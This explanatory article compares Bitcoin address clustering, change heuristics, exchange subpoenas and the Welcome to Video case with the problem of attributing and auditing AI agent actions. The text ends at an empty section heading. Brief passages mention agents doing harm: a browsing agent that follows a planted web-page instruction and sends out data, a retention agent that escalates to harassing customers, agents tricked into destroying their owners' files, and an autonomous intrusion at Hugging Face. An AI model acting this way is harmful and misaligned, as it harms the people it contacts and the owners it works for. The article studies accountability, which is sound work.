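# What cryptocurrency tracing teaches about attributing and auditing AI agent activity

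## What are a public ledger and an AI agent, and what does it mean to attribute an action?

Cryptocurrency tracing links payments on a public ledger to the people who made them. A public ledger, or blockchain, is a shared, append-only list of transactions that anyone can read and no single party can alter. It lists people by account identifiers instead of names, and since about 2011 investigators have developed ways to match the identifiers to names. AI agents now pose a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as write text. People on the receiving end of these actions can usually see what the agent did but often cannot tell who set it running.

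### A Bitcoin payment

Bitcoin, the first modern cryptocurrency, began operating in 2009. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto had published its design the year before in *Bitcoin*, a paper that aimed to let two strangers pay each other without a bank. In an ordinary transfer, the bank stops the customer from spending the same money twice. Nakamoto's design instead has payers announce every transaction to the whole network. If the network agrees on one order of events, a payee can check that the coins have not already gone to someone else. Tracing depends on this openness, which Bitcoin needs in order to work as money.

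Many computers keep copies of the ledger and add to it in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digest of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) caution against calling the ledger immutable. A longer competing chain can still displace the newest blocks, and a group with more than half of the network's block-making power could rewrite older ones, at great expense. The record of a payment is practically permanent once it is some hours old.

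To hold bitcoin, a person needs a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. Software generates a secret key, computes a public key from it, and then shortens the public key into an address, a string of characters that works as an account number. Both calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, so the owner can publish the address without revealing the secret key, which gives whoever holds it control of the address.

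Suppose that Alice has two addresses. One holds 0.6 bitcoin that Carol paid her, the other 0.5 that Dan paid her, and she owes Bob 1 bitcoin. Neither sum is enough alone, so her software builds a transaction like this:

| | Amount | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.6 | Alice's first address |
| Input | 0.5 | Alice's second address |
| Output | 1.0 | Bob's address |
| Output | 0.09 | a new address of Alice's |

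Each input points back to the earlier transaction that delivered the money. A transaction uses up its inputs whole, as a shopper hands over a banknote, so Alice has to send the change back to herself in the second output. The missing 0.01 is a fee for whoever adds the block. Alice signs with the secret keys of both input addresses. Her signature covers the amounts and destinations, so nobody who relays the transaction can redirect the money. Any computer on the network can check the signature against her public keys without learning the secret ones.

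A stranger reading the ledger sees two addresses paying two others, without the names in the table or the word "change". But the stranger can guess that one person held both input keys. Nakamoto anticipated this, writing that with several inputs "some linking is still unavoidable". Analysts call grouping addresses by such inferences clustering, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) describes it as a cornerstone of Bitcoin analysis.

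Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, keeps a running balance for each account instead. A payment lowers one balance and raises another, so there is no change to identify. Some Ethereum accounts have no secret key, because a program stored on the ledger controls them.

### Why an address is a pseudonym

Anyone can create a Bitcoin address without permission or proof of identity, and one person can have thousands. Nakamoto advised using a new one for every transaction. The ledger alone doesn't reveal a user's legal name, but it publicly shows every address and all of its transactions. An address is like an author's pen name. Once a reader learns the author's real name, they can attribute every book published under the pen name. Payments can be attributed the same way, even many years later, because they stay on the ledger.

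Yaga and colleagues explain that checking a signature links a transaction to the owner of a key, but the ledger can't link that owner to a real-world identity. That information has to come from outside the ledger. An exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, may have it because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the exchange to establish who its customers are. Sometimes the owner reveals it by posting an address on a personal website to ask for donations.

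A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key approved the payment. If a thief copies Alice's key and empties her addresses, the theft looks just like a payment by Alice on the ledger, and generally nobody can reverse it. The network checks that the coins exist and the signature is valid, but not what the payment is for, so it processes a ransom payment the same way as a rent payment.

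### One action by an AI agent

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into actions. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of the usual design to break into practice websites. On each turn, the model wrote some reasoning and one tool request, in a fixed format. A controlling program carried out the request and returned the result to the model, which then chose its next step. The cycle continued until the model called a tool named "finish" or had used twenty turns.

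Even a simple action of this sort involves several parties. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed confidential information.

The company is the operator, which means it deploys the agent and holds the account the agent runs on. It wrote the instructions and gave the agent access to the customer database and the mailbox. If it keeps logs, it can observe everything that passes through its own systems. The agent software combines the instructions, the customer record and the results so far into one long text and sends it to the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The vendor's computers return a draft and a request to use the email tool. The vendor can record the text that came in, the text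 that went out, the time, the session and the account. It cannot observe whether an email was sent, or what the operator's software did to the text beforehand. The agent software then calls the email tool, whose provider handles a message from a mailbox with valid credentials. The recipient gets an email with a sender's address, but the email need not indicate that a model wrote it, which vendor's model it was, or whose account was used.

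*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the same route and makes the receiving side responsible at each handover. The vendor is responsible for accepting and assessing the input, the agent software for accepting the model's recommendation and activating a tool, and the tool for allowing access. This is a useful way to lay out the path because every party has a responsibility beyond passing something along. It does not help the recipient at the end of the path, who cannot see any of the handovers.

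Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. The affected side can watch what the agent does, but only the vendor can watch the model calls behind it, and the vendor can't see their effects in the world. This gap appeared in a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. Hugging Face could not have looked this up, because there is no shared record of agent actions.

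Websites can identify some agents from their traffic much more easily than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. The developers of seven published a stable identifying string and a range of network addresses, which a site could use to recognise the agent. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21, the index found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. These figures describe products as of the end of 2025 and come from documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents.

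The same index shows that the roles of these parties can overlap. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent software for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers configure agents on top of OpenAI's models, and neither HubSpot nor the customer has a full view of what the other contributed. Nearly all of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few vendors hold a large share of the records that could help attribute an agent's actions. These vendor records don't exist when an operator downloads and runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy.

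### Attribution and audit

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an observed action. Auditing means reconstructing what was done and deciding whether it was permitted. In the case of the leaked email, the company already knows whose agent sent it, but an auditor would want to know which records the agent read, whether company policy allowed them to go to this recipient, and whether a person approved the message. The victim of an automated romance scam, by contrast, has every message saved and knows the conduct wasn't allowed, but doesn't know who is behind it.

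Current writing on agents often treats attribution and auditing together. For Nian and colleagues, auditing includes assigning responsibility: the auditor asks what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and "who or what was responsible". They describe responsibility as running along a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on package of instructions or code) to tool to service, so the "what" may be a badly written skill. That finding helps an engineer repair the system, but a victim who wants compensation can't sue a skill. *Right to History* (2026) also requires that the operator be able to prove to outsiders what happened. The operator's own log may not persuade anyone else.

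A public ledger comes close to establishing which payments were made, and anyone can inspect the proof. It does not identify the payer or payee by name, or show whether a payment was lawful. Cryptocurrency investigators could therefore put most of their effort into attribution, whereas someone investigating an AI agent may first have to find out what the agent did.

### From an event to a person

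Attribution is older than either technology, and the word has several meanings. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* illustrates them with an invented case. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group led by Sergey. Sergey recently had dinner with Ivan, a friend in the Russian security service, who mentioned that something at the San Francisco site was giving him trouble.

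Lin distinguishes between attributing an action to a machine, to the person at the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. He argues that the right one to look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only Karen's machine, while an arrest requires identifying George. A diplomatic protest would require evidence about Sergey and Ivan, and the dinner provides little.

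In both fields, attributing an action in practice means tracing an observed event to an identifier, the identifier to an account, and the account to a person.

| | Bitcoin payment | Computer intrusion | Agent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | transaction on the ledger | hostile traffic | email, web request, changed file |
| Identifier | address or cluster | IP address | sender or IP address, or distinctive text that reaches the vendor's logs |
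| Account | customer account at an exchange | internet subscription | account with the model vendor |
| Person | the customer on file | the subscriber, or an intruder using the connection | the operator |

Different organisations hold the links, and any link can fail. In Lin's example, investigators get the IP address from the attacked computer, look up its internet provider, and use a subpoena to get the subscriber's name. The provider may already have deleted the log, or may share one address among many customers. If every step works, the investigators learn that the subscriber is Karen.

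### The account holder and the person to blame

Karen is the account holder, and she has done nothing wrong. A stolen Bitcoin key leads to the same mistake, since the theft victim appears to be the payer. Agents widen the gap between what an account does and what its holder intends, because the holder can be the true source of an action, with no intruder involved, and still not have wanted it. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another of their examples, a browsing agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction and begins sending data out. The chain correctly leads to the operator in both cases, but in the second, the person who meant harm is the page's author, who has no account anywhere in the chain.

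An operator who did not intend an agent's action may still be at fault for carelessness, but others may have been careless too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies, found that people could get agents to act against their owners' interests, such as by destroying files. It asks whether the fault then lies with the developers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access or with the model's provider. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that measuring each party's contribution to an outcome does not settle who should bear responsibility for it. In its example of an agent that strays while navigating the web, a skill developer who set no limits on retrieval and a platform operator who did not enforce limits on navigation each bear part of the responsibility.

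Ordinary judgement does not simply follow the causal chain either. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered a case in which a user told an AI system to obtain money, the AI carried out a harmful act, and the developer had skipped security evaluations. They gave the developer and the AI similar scores for causing the harm and for being able to foresee it, although the developer was far removed from the act.

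Sometimes a trace may not lead to a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent can keep running after its owner has died, and that shell companies or decentralised networks can hide who controls it. Identifying the account is still useful, because a vendor that knows which account is behind an agent can suspend it and stop the harm before an investigator or a court decides who is to blame.

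## How do investigators get from a Bitcoin transaction to a named person?

Suppose that an extortionist demands 2 bitcoin and the victim pays them to address A. The investigator who takes up the case has that address and the public ledger, and nothing else. Two later transactions turn out to matter:

| | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 1 | A (2.0), B (0.5) | D (2.2), E (0.2996) |
| Transaction 2 | B (0.7), C (0.4) | X (1.0996) |

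Fees explain the small gaps between inputs and outputs. B appears twice because it received more money in between. To get from these two lines to a name, the investigator groups the addresses that one party seems to control, works out which outputs are change, labels the addresses of known businesses, follows the money to a business that identifies its customers, and makes a legal demand for the customer's records.

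### Addresses that spend together

The multi-input heuristic generalises the guess about Alice's two addresses by assuming that whoever controls one input address of a transaction controls them all. A and B are both inputs to transaction 1, so they go in one cluster. B and C are both inputs to transaction 2, so C joins that cluster, even though A and C never appear in the same transaction.

Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, considered this inference "quite safe" because strangers are unlikely to share their secret keys. But strangers can create a joint transaction without sharing keys, since each can sign for their own input, and some privacy tools arrange such transactions to mislead analysts. Applied to the whole ledger as of April 2013, the heuristic reduced about 12 million addresses to 5.6 million clusters, plus about a million addresses it couldn't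 group because they had never spent anything.

The controller of a cluster does not necessarily own the money in it. Meiklejohn and colleagues define the controller as the party expected to take part in an address's transactions. An online wallet service that holds coins for thousands of customers controls all the addresses it creates for them, so an analyst who finds its cluster has identified the service but not its customers.

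If everyone followed Nakamoto's advice to use a new address for each transaction, the heuristic would link far fewer addresses. In the example, if B's owner had taken the second payment at a new address, the two transactions would have had no address in common, and C would have stayed separate. Harrigan and Fretter examined Bitcoin's first seven years and found that people often reused addresses. Many payers also combined addresses when they could have made several smaller payments from separate ones.

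Analysts also benefit because a merge usually adds a single address to a much larger cluster. Earlier groupings therefore stay valid, and a new address soon joins a cluster that somebody may already have identified. Two large clusters rarely merge, and Harrigan and Fretter treat such a merge as a possible sign of error.

They counted 1,955 clusters that each contained between a thousand and ten million addresses. Together, these clusters held 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs and 18% of the inputs that spent them. Many belonged to big services such as exchanges and gambling sites, so an analyst who can name those services can identify one party to many payments.

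Clustering results depend greatly on how a service operates, as two exchanges show. Mt. Gox, once a major exchange, let customers import their secret keys for a time. The heuristic then merged customers' addresses with the exchange's into a cluster of more than ten million, which Harrigan and Fretter had to exclude from their count. Coinbase, a large American exchange, is missing from many analyses because no single cluster covers all its dealings with customers.

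### Which output is the change?

The multi-input heuristic misses any address that never spends alongside another. In transaction 1, either D or E is probably the extortionist's change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, found that about three quarters of all transactions up to June 2021 had two outputs, and assumed that one is normally the payment and the other the change. The ledger doesn't record which is which, so analysts look for clues and turn them into rules called change heuristics.

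The amounts suggest that E is the change. If 0.2996 had been the payment, A or B could have covered it alone, and a well-designed wallet program would not have used both. A payment of 2.2 needs both. People also tend to pay round sums, and what is left after the payment and the fee is seldom round.

Wallet software supplies more clues. A wallet program often creates a new address for change, in the same format as the input addresses, whereas the payee's address may already have appeared on the ledger. When the owner later spends the change, the program is likely to leave the same technical traces, such as the order in which it lists inputs. Möser and Narayanan assembled 26 variants of these rules. They combined them because most gave an answer for only a small share of transactions, and their usefulness varied as wallet programs changed.

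Sometimes the owner's later spending reveals which output was the change. If the extortionist later spends E together with A, the multi-input heuristic adds E to the cluster, and the investigator learns that E was the change in transaction 1.

Meiklejohn and colleagues used a deliberately strict rule that labelled an output as change only if its address had never appeared before and all the other output addresses had. They also skipped newly created coins and any transaction that returned money to one of its own input addresses. If D and E were both new, this rule would label neither as change, even though the amounts suggest that E is the change.

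The researchers made the rule strict because one wrong link can merge two large clusters. An intermediate version put Mt. Gox, Silk Road (an online drug market) and several other services into a single cluster of 1.6 million addresses. Some users had reused change addresses or chosen their own, so the researchers excluded transactions that showed these patterns. The final version identified 3.5 million change addresses and reduced the number of clusters to 3.4 million. The researchers considered it less robust than the multi-input heuristic because it relies on how wallet software usually behaves, which programmers or criminals can change.

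### Putting names on clusters

The investigator now has a cluster containing A, B, C and probably E, but no name. Investigators get names from attribution tags, which link an address or cluster to a real-world service or person. Some tags come from owners who publish their own addresses, for instance in their signatures on Bitcoin forums. Meiklejohn and colleagues collected over 5,000 such tags from one website, but trusted them less than what they could observe themselves.

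The team learned which addresses a service used by becoming its customer. An exchange has to give customers an address for deposits, and it pays withdrawals from its own addresses. The team made 344 transactions with services of various kinds. They contributed computing power to mining pools, groups that share the reward for adding blocks, and received payouts from 11. They kept money with 10 wallet services, used 26 exchanges, played at poker sites, and bought coffee, silver coins and a used CD. They tagged Silk Road's addresses by keeping a wallet there, without buying anything. They also tried four services that promised to launder coins, one of which kept their money.

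This gave them 1,070 hand-tagged addresses. A tag on one address labels every address in its cluster, so the team could name 2,197 clusters containing more than 1.8 million addresses. That is fewer than one cluster in a thousand, but about 15% of all addresses then on the ledger. The names were overwhelmingly those of services, so the team could identify a payment to Mt. Gox but not the customer who made it.

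Tracing tools for law enforcement are now a multibillion-dollar business, according to *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (Avice, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2025), and those tools depend on tags. GraphSense, an open-source tracing platform, offers more than 500,000 public tags. They come from many sources and don't always agree. In one example, two tags on the same address give the owner's name as "btc-e" and "btc-e.com", and its category as "exchange" and "service". A person would recognize these as the same company, but tracing software may count them as two. A wrong tag does more damage, because clustering copies it to every other address in the group. Avice and colleagues warn that this kind of error could lead to a false accusation.

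### Following the money to an exchange

Suppose the investigator's tags show that X belongs to an exchange's cluster. Whoever controls A, B and C has therefore sent 1.0996 bitcoin to that exchange. None of this money came from the victim, because the ransom went from A to D and E in transaction 1, and the deposit came from other coins at B and C. Clustering has connected the extortionist to the exchange through unrelated money, which is enough to look for a name. To recover the ransom, the investigator would still have to follow D and E.

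To follow coins forward, the analyst has to decide at each transaction which output still belongs to the same person. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this for a pattern they call a peeling chain. Someone with a large sum pays a small part of it to one address and sends the rest to a new change address, then repeats the process from there, sometimes hundreds of times. The analyst follows the change from one transaction to the next and checks each payee against the tags.

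The researchers tried this on an address that had received 613,326 bitcoin in eight months of 2012 and at its height held 5% of all bitcoin in existence. Their clustering assigned it to Silk Road, though some observers thought it belonged to the man behind a large Ponzi scheme. When the owner emptied it, the last 158,336 bitcoin split into three peeling chains, which the researchers followed for 100 steps each. Of the 300 payments from these chains, 54 went to exchanges. An exchange could match each of those deposits to a customer, though the tracing didn't settle who owned the original address.

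They also examined seven thefts and saw coins reach known exchanges in six of them. The theft of 3,171 bitcoin from Betcoin, a gambling site, was the easiest to follow. The thief left the coins alone until the price soared in March 2013, then moved them into a peeling chain. Ten steps along, a payment went to an exchange called Bitcoin-24, and after ten more steps another went to Mt. Gox. In all, 374 of the stolen bitcoin, about an eighth, went to exchanges, but an investigator needs only one deposit to ask for a name. Thieves who split and recombined their coins were much harder to follow. In the seventh case, the theft of coins from individuals' computers, most of the money had not moved.

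The researchers conceded that a thief could easily defeat their change heuristic, and said only that none of the thieves they studied seemed to have tried. Their other argument relies less on criminals being careless, because a thief who wants to spend a large sum must turn it into ordinary money, and in 2013 the researchers saw no way to do that at scale without an exchange.

Following coins beyond the exchange rarely makes sense. An exchange can settle trades between its customers in its private books, without a transaction on the ledger. It also generally pools deposits, so the next coins to leave it probably belong to somebody else. To go further, the investigator needs the exchange's records.

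### Asking the exchange for a name

An exchange commonly gives each customer a separate deposit address. The ledger connects X only to the exchange, but the exchange's database connects it to the account of one customer, whom we can call Erin. Depending on the exchange and the rules it must follow, her file may contain her name, identity documents, email address, phone number, bank details and the IP addresses she logged in from.

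These records show that Erin's account received the money, but not yet that she controls A, B and C. She may have sold the extortionist a car and given X as the payment address. The file may help decide between these explanations. For example, the car sale would become much less plausible if Erin's account had earlier sent withdrawals to B and C.

When people keep their coins in their own software, without a company holding them, investigators have no customer records to ask for. A US federal court, in *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703*, quoted an earlier ruling that such coins are "like cash in a personal safe or hidden under the mattress", while coins held by a service are like money in a bank account.

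American investigators can often get exchange records with a subpoena. This is an order to hand over evidence, and unlike a search warrant, it doesn't require a judge to find probable cause first. Richard Gratkowski, a customer of a website that sold child sexual abuse material, challenged this practice. Agents had used a tracing service to identify the site's cluster, then sent Coinbase a grand jury subpoena for information on every customer who had paid into it. Coinbase named Gratkowski. The agents used that information to get a warrant to search his house, where they found a hard drive containing the material, and he admitted being a customer.

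Gratkowski argued that the ledger analysis and the subpoena both violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020). Under American law, people generally have no protected expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Gratkowski relied on a 2018 exception in which the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, but the judges thought Bitcoin records were more like bank records. The ledger contains only an amount and two addresses, which anyone can read, and Coinbase's files cover only a customer's virtual currency transactions. A Bitcoin payment also takes a deliberate act, while a phone reveals its location just by being switched on. The judges added that Bitcoin, unlike phones,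 is not a pervasive part of daily life, so this part of their reasoning would weaken if it became one. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

### Welcome to Video

The court did not name the website, because an investigation was still under way when the case began. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide* (2019) lists Gratkowski among the users of Welcome to Video, a site that sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin from 2015 to 2018. Welcome to Video ran on Tor, a network that hides the location of websites and their visitors. Customers gave only a username and password to open an account. The court's opinion and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2019) together allow a fairly complete account of how agents identified the people involved.

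| What agents learned | How they learned it | Ledger or outside record |
|---|---|---|
| One of the site's addresses | An undercover agent opened an account, and the site assigned it an address for payments | Outside |
| Thousands more of its addresses | Analysts grouped the addresses into a cluster | Ledger |
| The names of some customers | Coinbase answered a subpoena | Outside |
| The server's IP address | Agents read the source code of the site's home page | Outside |
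| The name and home of the operator, Jong Woo Son | A South Korean telecommunications provider had registered the IP address to him | Outside |
| Which users paid, and what they downloaded | Agents compared payments with customer data on the seized server | Both |

The ledger yielded a cluster and the payments into it. Every name came from a record that somebody else kept.

Clustering was still essential. The site gave each account its own payment address and created more than 1.3 million addresses, so an undercover agent with one account would see only one. But an operator who receives many small payments usually combines them before spending them. The Fifth Circuit described this as common practice for organisations, and the multi-input heuristic detects it. Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Downing of the Justice Department's Criminal Division told reporters that the investigation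 began in August 2017 by following funds on the ledger, and that Chainalysis, a private tracing company, gave significant help. By March 2018 the site had received at least 420 bitcoin in some 7,300 transactions, worth over $370,000 at the time.

In the extortion example, the investigator grouped the suspect's addresses and looked for a payment to an exchange. Here, agents grouped the addresses of the site that took the money and asked an exchange, Coinbase, who had sent it. A customer who pays from a Coinbase account spends from an address that Coinbase controls, so an outsider has little chance of telling one customer from another on the ledger. But Coinbase could search its own records for payments to the listed addresses, so nobody had to guess which output was change or decide which addresses belonged to Gratkowski.

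The cluster, the subpoena and the search of his house were enough for police to arrest Gratkowski in January 2018, two months before they had the server.

Officials gave two accounts of how they found the server. In the press release, Don Fort, then head of criminal investigation at the Internal Revenue Service, credited "the sophisticated tracing of bitcoin transactions" with revealing its location and its administrator. In the complaint, Christopher Janczewski, an agent from the same service, wrote that on 1 September 2017 agents chose "View Page Source" in the browser and found that the site had failed to conceal its server's IP address. The provider's registration then led to Son's home, where South Korean police found the server in his bedroom. The complaint is the better evidence because Janczewski signed it under penalty of perjury and it gives a date and a method. Tracing may have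 brought agents to the site and given them a reason to study it, but the complaint cites no ledger evidence for the server's location.

The server made the case much larger. It held customer data that generally tied each bitcoin payment to a username, and it recorded what that user had downloaded, which investigators could not have learned from the ledger. US agencies shared the data abroad and sent leads to 38 countries, and police arrested 337 people.

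The complaint concerns 24 customer accounts at three exchanges, and it shows how several weak identifiers can support one another. Some customers included their Welcome to Video username in a payment memo. An ordinary Bitcoin transfer has no place for a memo, so these memos probably came from the exchange's records. One account matched four usernames on the site. Another paid the site directly once and made three payments to a separate cluster, which also paid Welcome to Video. From the other payments to that cluster, the investigators concluded that its owner was also selling abuse material.

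Son also needed accounts to turn his bitcoin into cash. South Korean prosecutors charged him in 2022 with concealing about 400 million won of the site's income. Choi reported in *Prosecution Adds Charges of Concealing Criminal Proceeds and Gambling Against Son Jung-woo* that he had sold the bitcoin through several cryptocurrency accounts and moved the money into his father's account. Kim reported in *Son Jung-woo, Operator of Welcome to Video, Admits to Crime Proceeds Concealment* that he admitted the charges in court.

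Four of the 24 exchange accounts had no registered name. For one, the exchange had an email address and a phone number with a Texas area code. Another had an email address and logins only from South Korea, and its owner later wrote to ask whether law enforcement had stopped the account because of a video. A third had no email address, but it had a phone number with an Eastern European country code, and its owner had used the same username at the exchange and on Welcome to Video. For the fourth, the exchange had only an email address. Its owner had opened the account, funded it within half an hour, paid Welcome to Video within two hours, and never logged in again.

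## How often is tracing wrong, and how have courts judged it?

An investigator who groups addresses into a cluster seldom learns whether the grouping was right. The ledger shows that B and C spent together, but not who held the keys, and the owner has little reason to say. To measure how often a method errs, researchers need ground truth, a set of cases where they already know the correct answer. Tracing companies may have plenty, but they rarely share it. When Möser and Narayanan tested the change heuristics in 2021, they knew of only one earlier study with suitable data, in which Jonas Nick had used a weakness in a wallet program in 2015 to extract the addresses of 37,585 wallets.

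### Measuring the change heuristics

Möser and Narayanan built a much larger test set from the ledger itself. They looked for two-output transactions whose payers had later revealed which output was change, as the extortionist would by spending E together with A. They found 53.41 million candidates and discarded any that looked doubtful or too easy. These included about a million in which both outputs seemed to belong to the payer, another 370,000 from the oversized Mt. Gox cluster, and 15 million in which the payer had reused an address that analysts could already recognise as change without a heuristic. (One gambling site, SatoshiDice, used just 50 change addresses for 5.77 million transactions.) That left 35.26 million transactions, about one in twenty of all those on the ledger.

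They ran each of their 26 heuristics on this set. A heuristic could pick the change, wrongly pick the payment, or give no answer. The first two columns below show each heuristic's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| The heuristic picks the output that... | Picked the change | Picked the payment | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
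| has the less round amount (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| is smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| has the same address format as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| its owner later spends with the same time-lock setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| its owner later spends in a transaction with the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31.3% |

A heuristic's false-positive rate can understate how often its answers are wrong, because the rate also counts transactions where the heuristic gives no answer. The address-format heuristic mistakes the payment for change in 3.1% of transactions, but it gives an answer in only about a quarter of them, so roughly one in nine of its answers is wrong.

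Combining the heuristics worked far better. The researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They kept each cluster's transactions together in either the training set or the test set, so that the program could not score well just by recognising a familiar wallet. When it mislabelled 0.06% of payments as change, it found 82% of the change outputs, compared with 39% for a simple vote among the heuristics at the same false-positive rate.

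These figures depend on the accuracy of the test set, which relies on the multi-input heuristic for its answers. The researchers removed the joint transactions they could recognise, but any they missed could have introduced wrong answers. The set also over-represents people who reuse addresses and combine their coins, so a careful money launderer is less likely to appear in it. About 39% of its transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 8% of the transactions whose change was still unknown.

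One further test covered 11,196 ransom payments, and another covered 268,774 payments between known services. Given a change output and a payment picked at random, the program ranked the change higher 99.6% of the time in the first test and 97.6% in the second. These results are encouraging, although researchers had inferred the correct answers in these sets too.

Clustering also misses links that exist. When Möser and Narayanan added the program's predictions to the multi-input clusters, their estimate of the bitcoin that 15 darknet markets had sent to exchanges rose 14%, from 823,839 to 937,330. For one market, Evolution, it rose 70%. If the added links are right, an analyst using the multi-input heuristic alone would have missed the additional bitcoin.

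### How small errors grow

Suppose an analyst uses a method with a 0.5% false-positive rate to make 1,000 independent decisions, none of which should produce a link. The analyst can expect 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 false links, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The same arithmetic applies when a vendor searches the logs of many AI agents for a match.

Real decisions are not independent, because a heuristic that is wrong about one transaction from a wallet program will probably be wrong about others from the same program. The expected number of errors stays the same, but they are concentrated in a few badly wrong clusters, and many clusters have none.

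Möser and Narayanan ran into this problem when they applied their program to the whole ledger. They accepted an output as change only if the program gave it a probability of at least 99%. In testing, this threshold had produced a false-positive rate of 0.044%, less than a tenth of the rate in the example. But the program was classifying about 300 million transactions, so even this rate would produce about 130,000 false links. When the researchers merged clusters based on its predictions, they got a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 services they had tags for.

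One false link between two large clusters can cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong. If an exchange pays a drug market on a customer's behalf, and an analyst mistakes the payment for change returned to the exchange, the analyst will merge the exchange and the market into one cluster. Every exchange customer then seems to have dealt with the drug market. A subpoena like the one in the Welcome to Video case would return the names of people who had only paid the exchange.

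The researchers fixed most of the damage by also using the program's predictions about payments. If the program predicted with near certainty that one cluster had paid another, they kept the two separate, even if a different transaction suggested merging them. This rule blocked 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which tagged services were merged. The result still depended on the threshold, with 12 such cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 60 at 1%.

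They also tried the idea behind Meiklejohn and colleagues' change heuristic without the manual corrections its designers had recommended, and it put 177 tagged services into one cluster. Clustering can therefore be very accurate or nearly useless depending on thresholds and corrections, and outsiders usually can't inspect either in a commercial tool.

### Wrong labels and second opinions

A correct cluster can still have the wrong name. Möser and Narayanan took the 100 largest clusters in their test set and looked up 25 addresses from each on WalletExplorer, a public tagging site. In one cluster, some addresses were tagged as LocalBitcoins and others as AnxPro, a different business. Either the clustering had merged two companies or the site had mislabelled one, and the tags alone could not show which. The researchers dropped the cluster from their data. One conflict in a hundred is reassuring,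 but these were large clusters, which are probably easier to label than an obscure criminal's.

An analyst learns little by checking a label against the company that supplied it. Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, avoided this mistake in assembling a public dataset of more than $900 million in ransomware payments. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many victims hire a negotiator to deal with the attackers and send the money. The researchers found that many known ransoms came from two closely related clusters, probably connected to one such negotiator. They then looked for other payments from those clusters that resembled ransoms.

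The study used labels from Crystal, a tracing company, to decide whether money had gone on to a known ransomware group. It used a second company's data only to validate the results, and reports a low false-positive rate. This is a much better test than asking Crystal to confirm conclusions drawn from its own labels, but it would not catch a mistake both companies made, for instance by copying the same wrong tag from a public forum.

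Tracing companies don't publish the addresses behind their ransomware estimates, since they may still be helping the police with investigations. Outsiders can see that a total has changed but can't check why. Industry reports first estimated 2020 ransom payments at $350 million, and Chainalysis later estimated them at $905 million. Cable and colleagues think the early figure was low because victims had not reported their payments. Missing labels explain that gap better than false ones, but someone with only the totals could not have corrected either kind of error.

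### What the law asks of tracing evidence

Secrecy matters more once a tracing result is evidence against someone. How much more depends on the stage of the case, because American law requires different levels of certainty at each stage. Police need probable cause to search a house, and they can rely on tracing that might not qualify as expert evidence at trial. The result is then a lead that the search may confirm or refute. When agents searched Richard Gratkowski's house, they found the hard drive, so the case against him no longer depended on whether the cluster was right.

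Expert testimony at a federal trial must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, explains that a December 2023 amendment clarified the burden of proof. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. To assess reliability, judges use the factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it.

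A method can fail one of these factors and still reach the jury. The committee that drafted the amendment wrote that the judge should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible". Evidence can therefore be admissible even if no one has shown how accurate it is. In a criminal trial, the jury must then decide whether all the evidence together proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The Bitcoin Fog case

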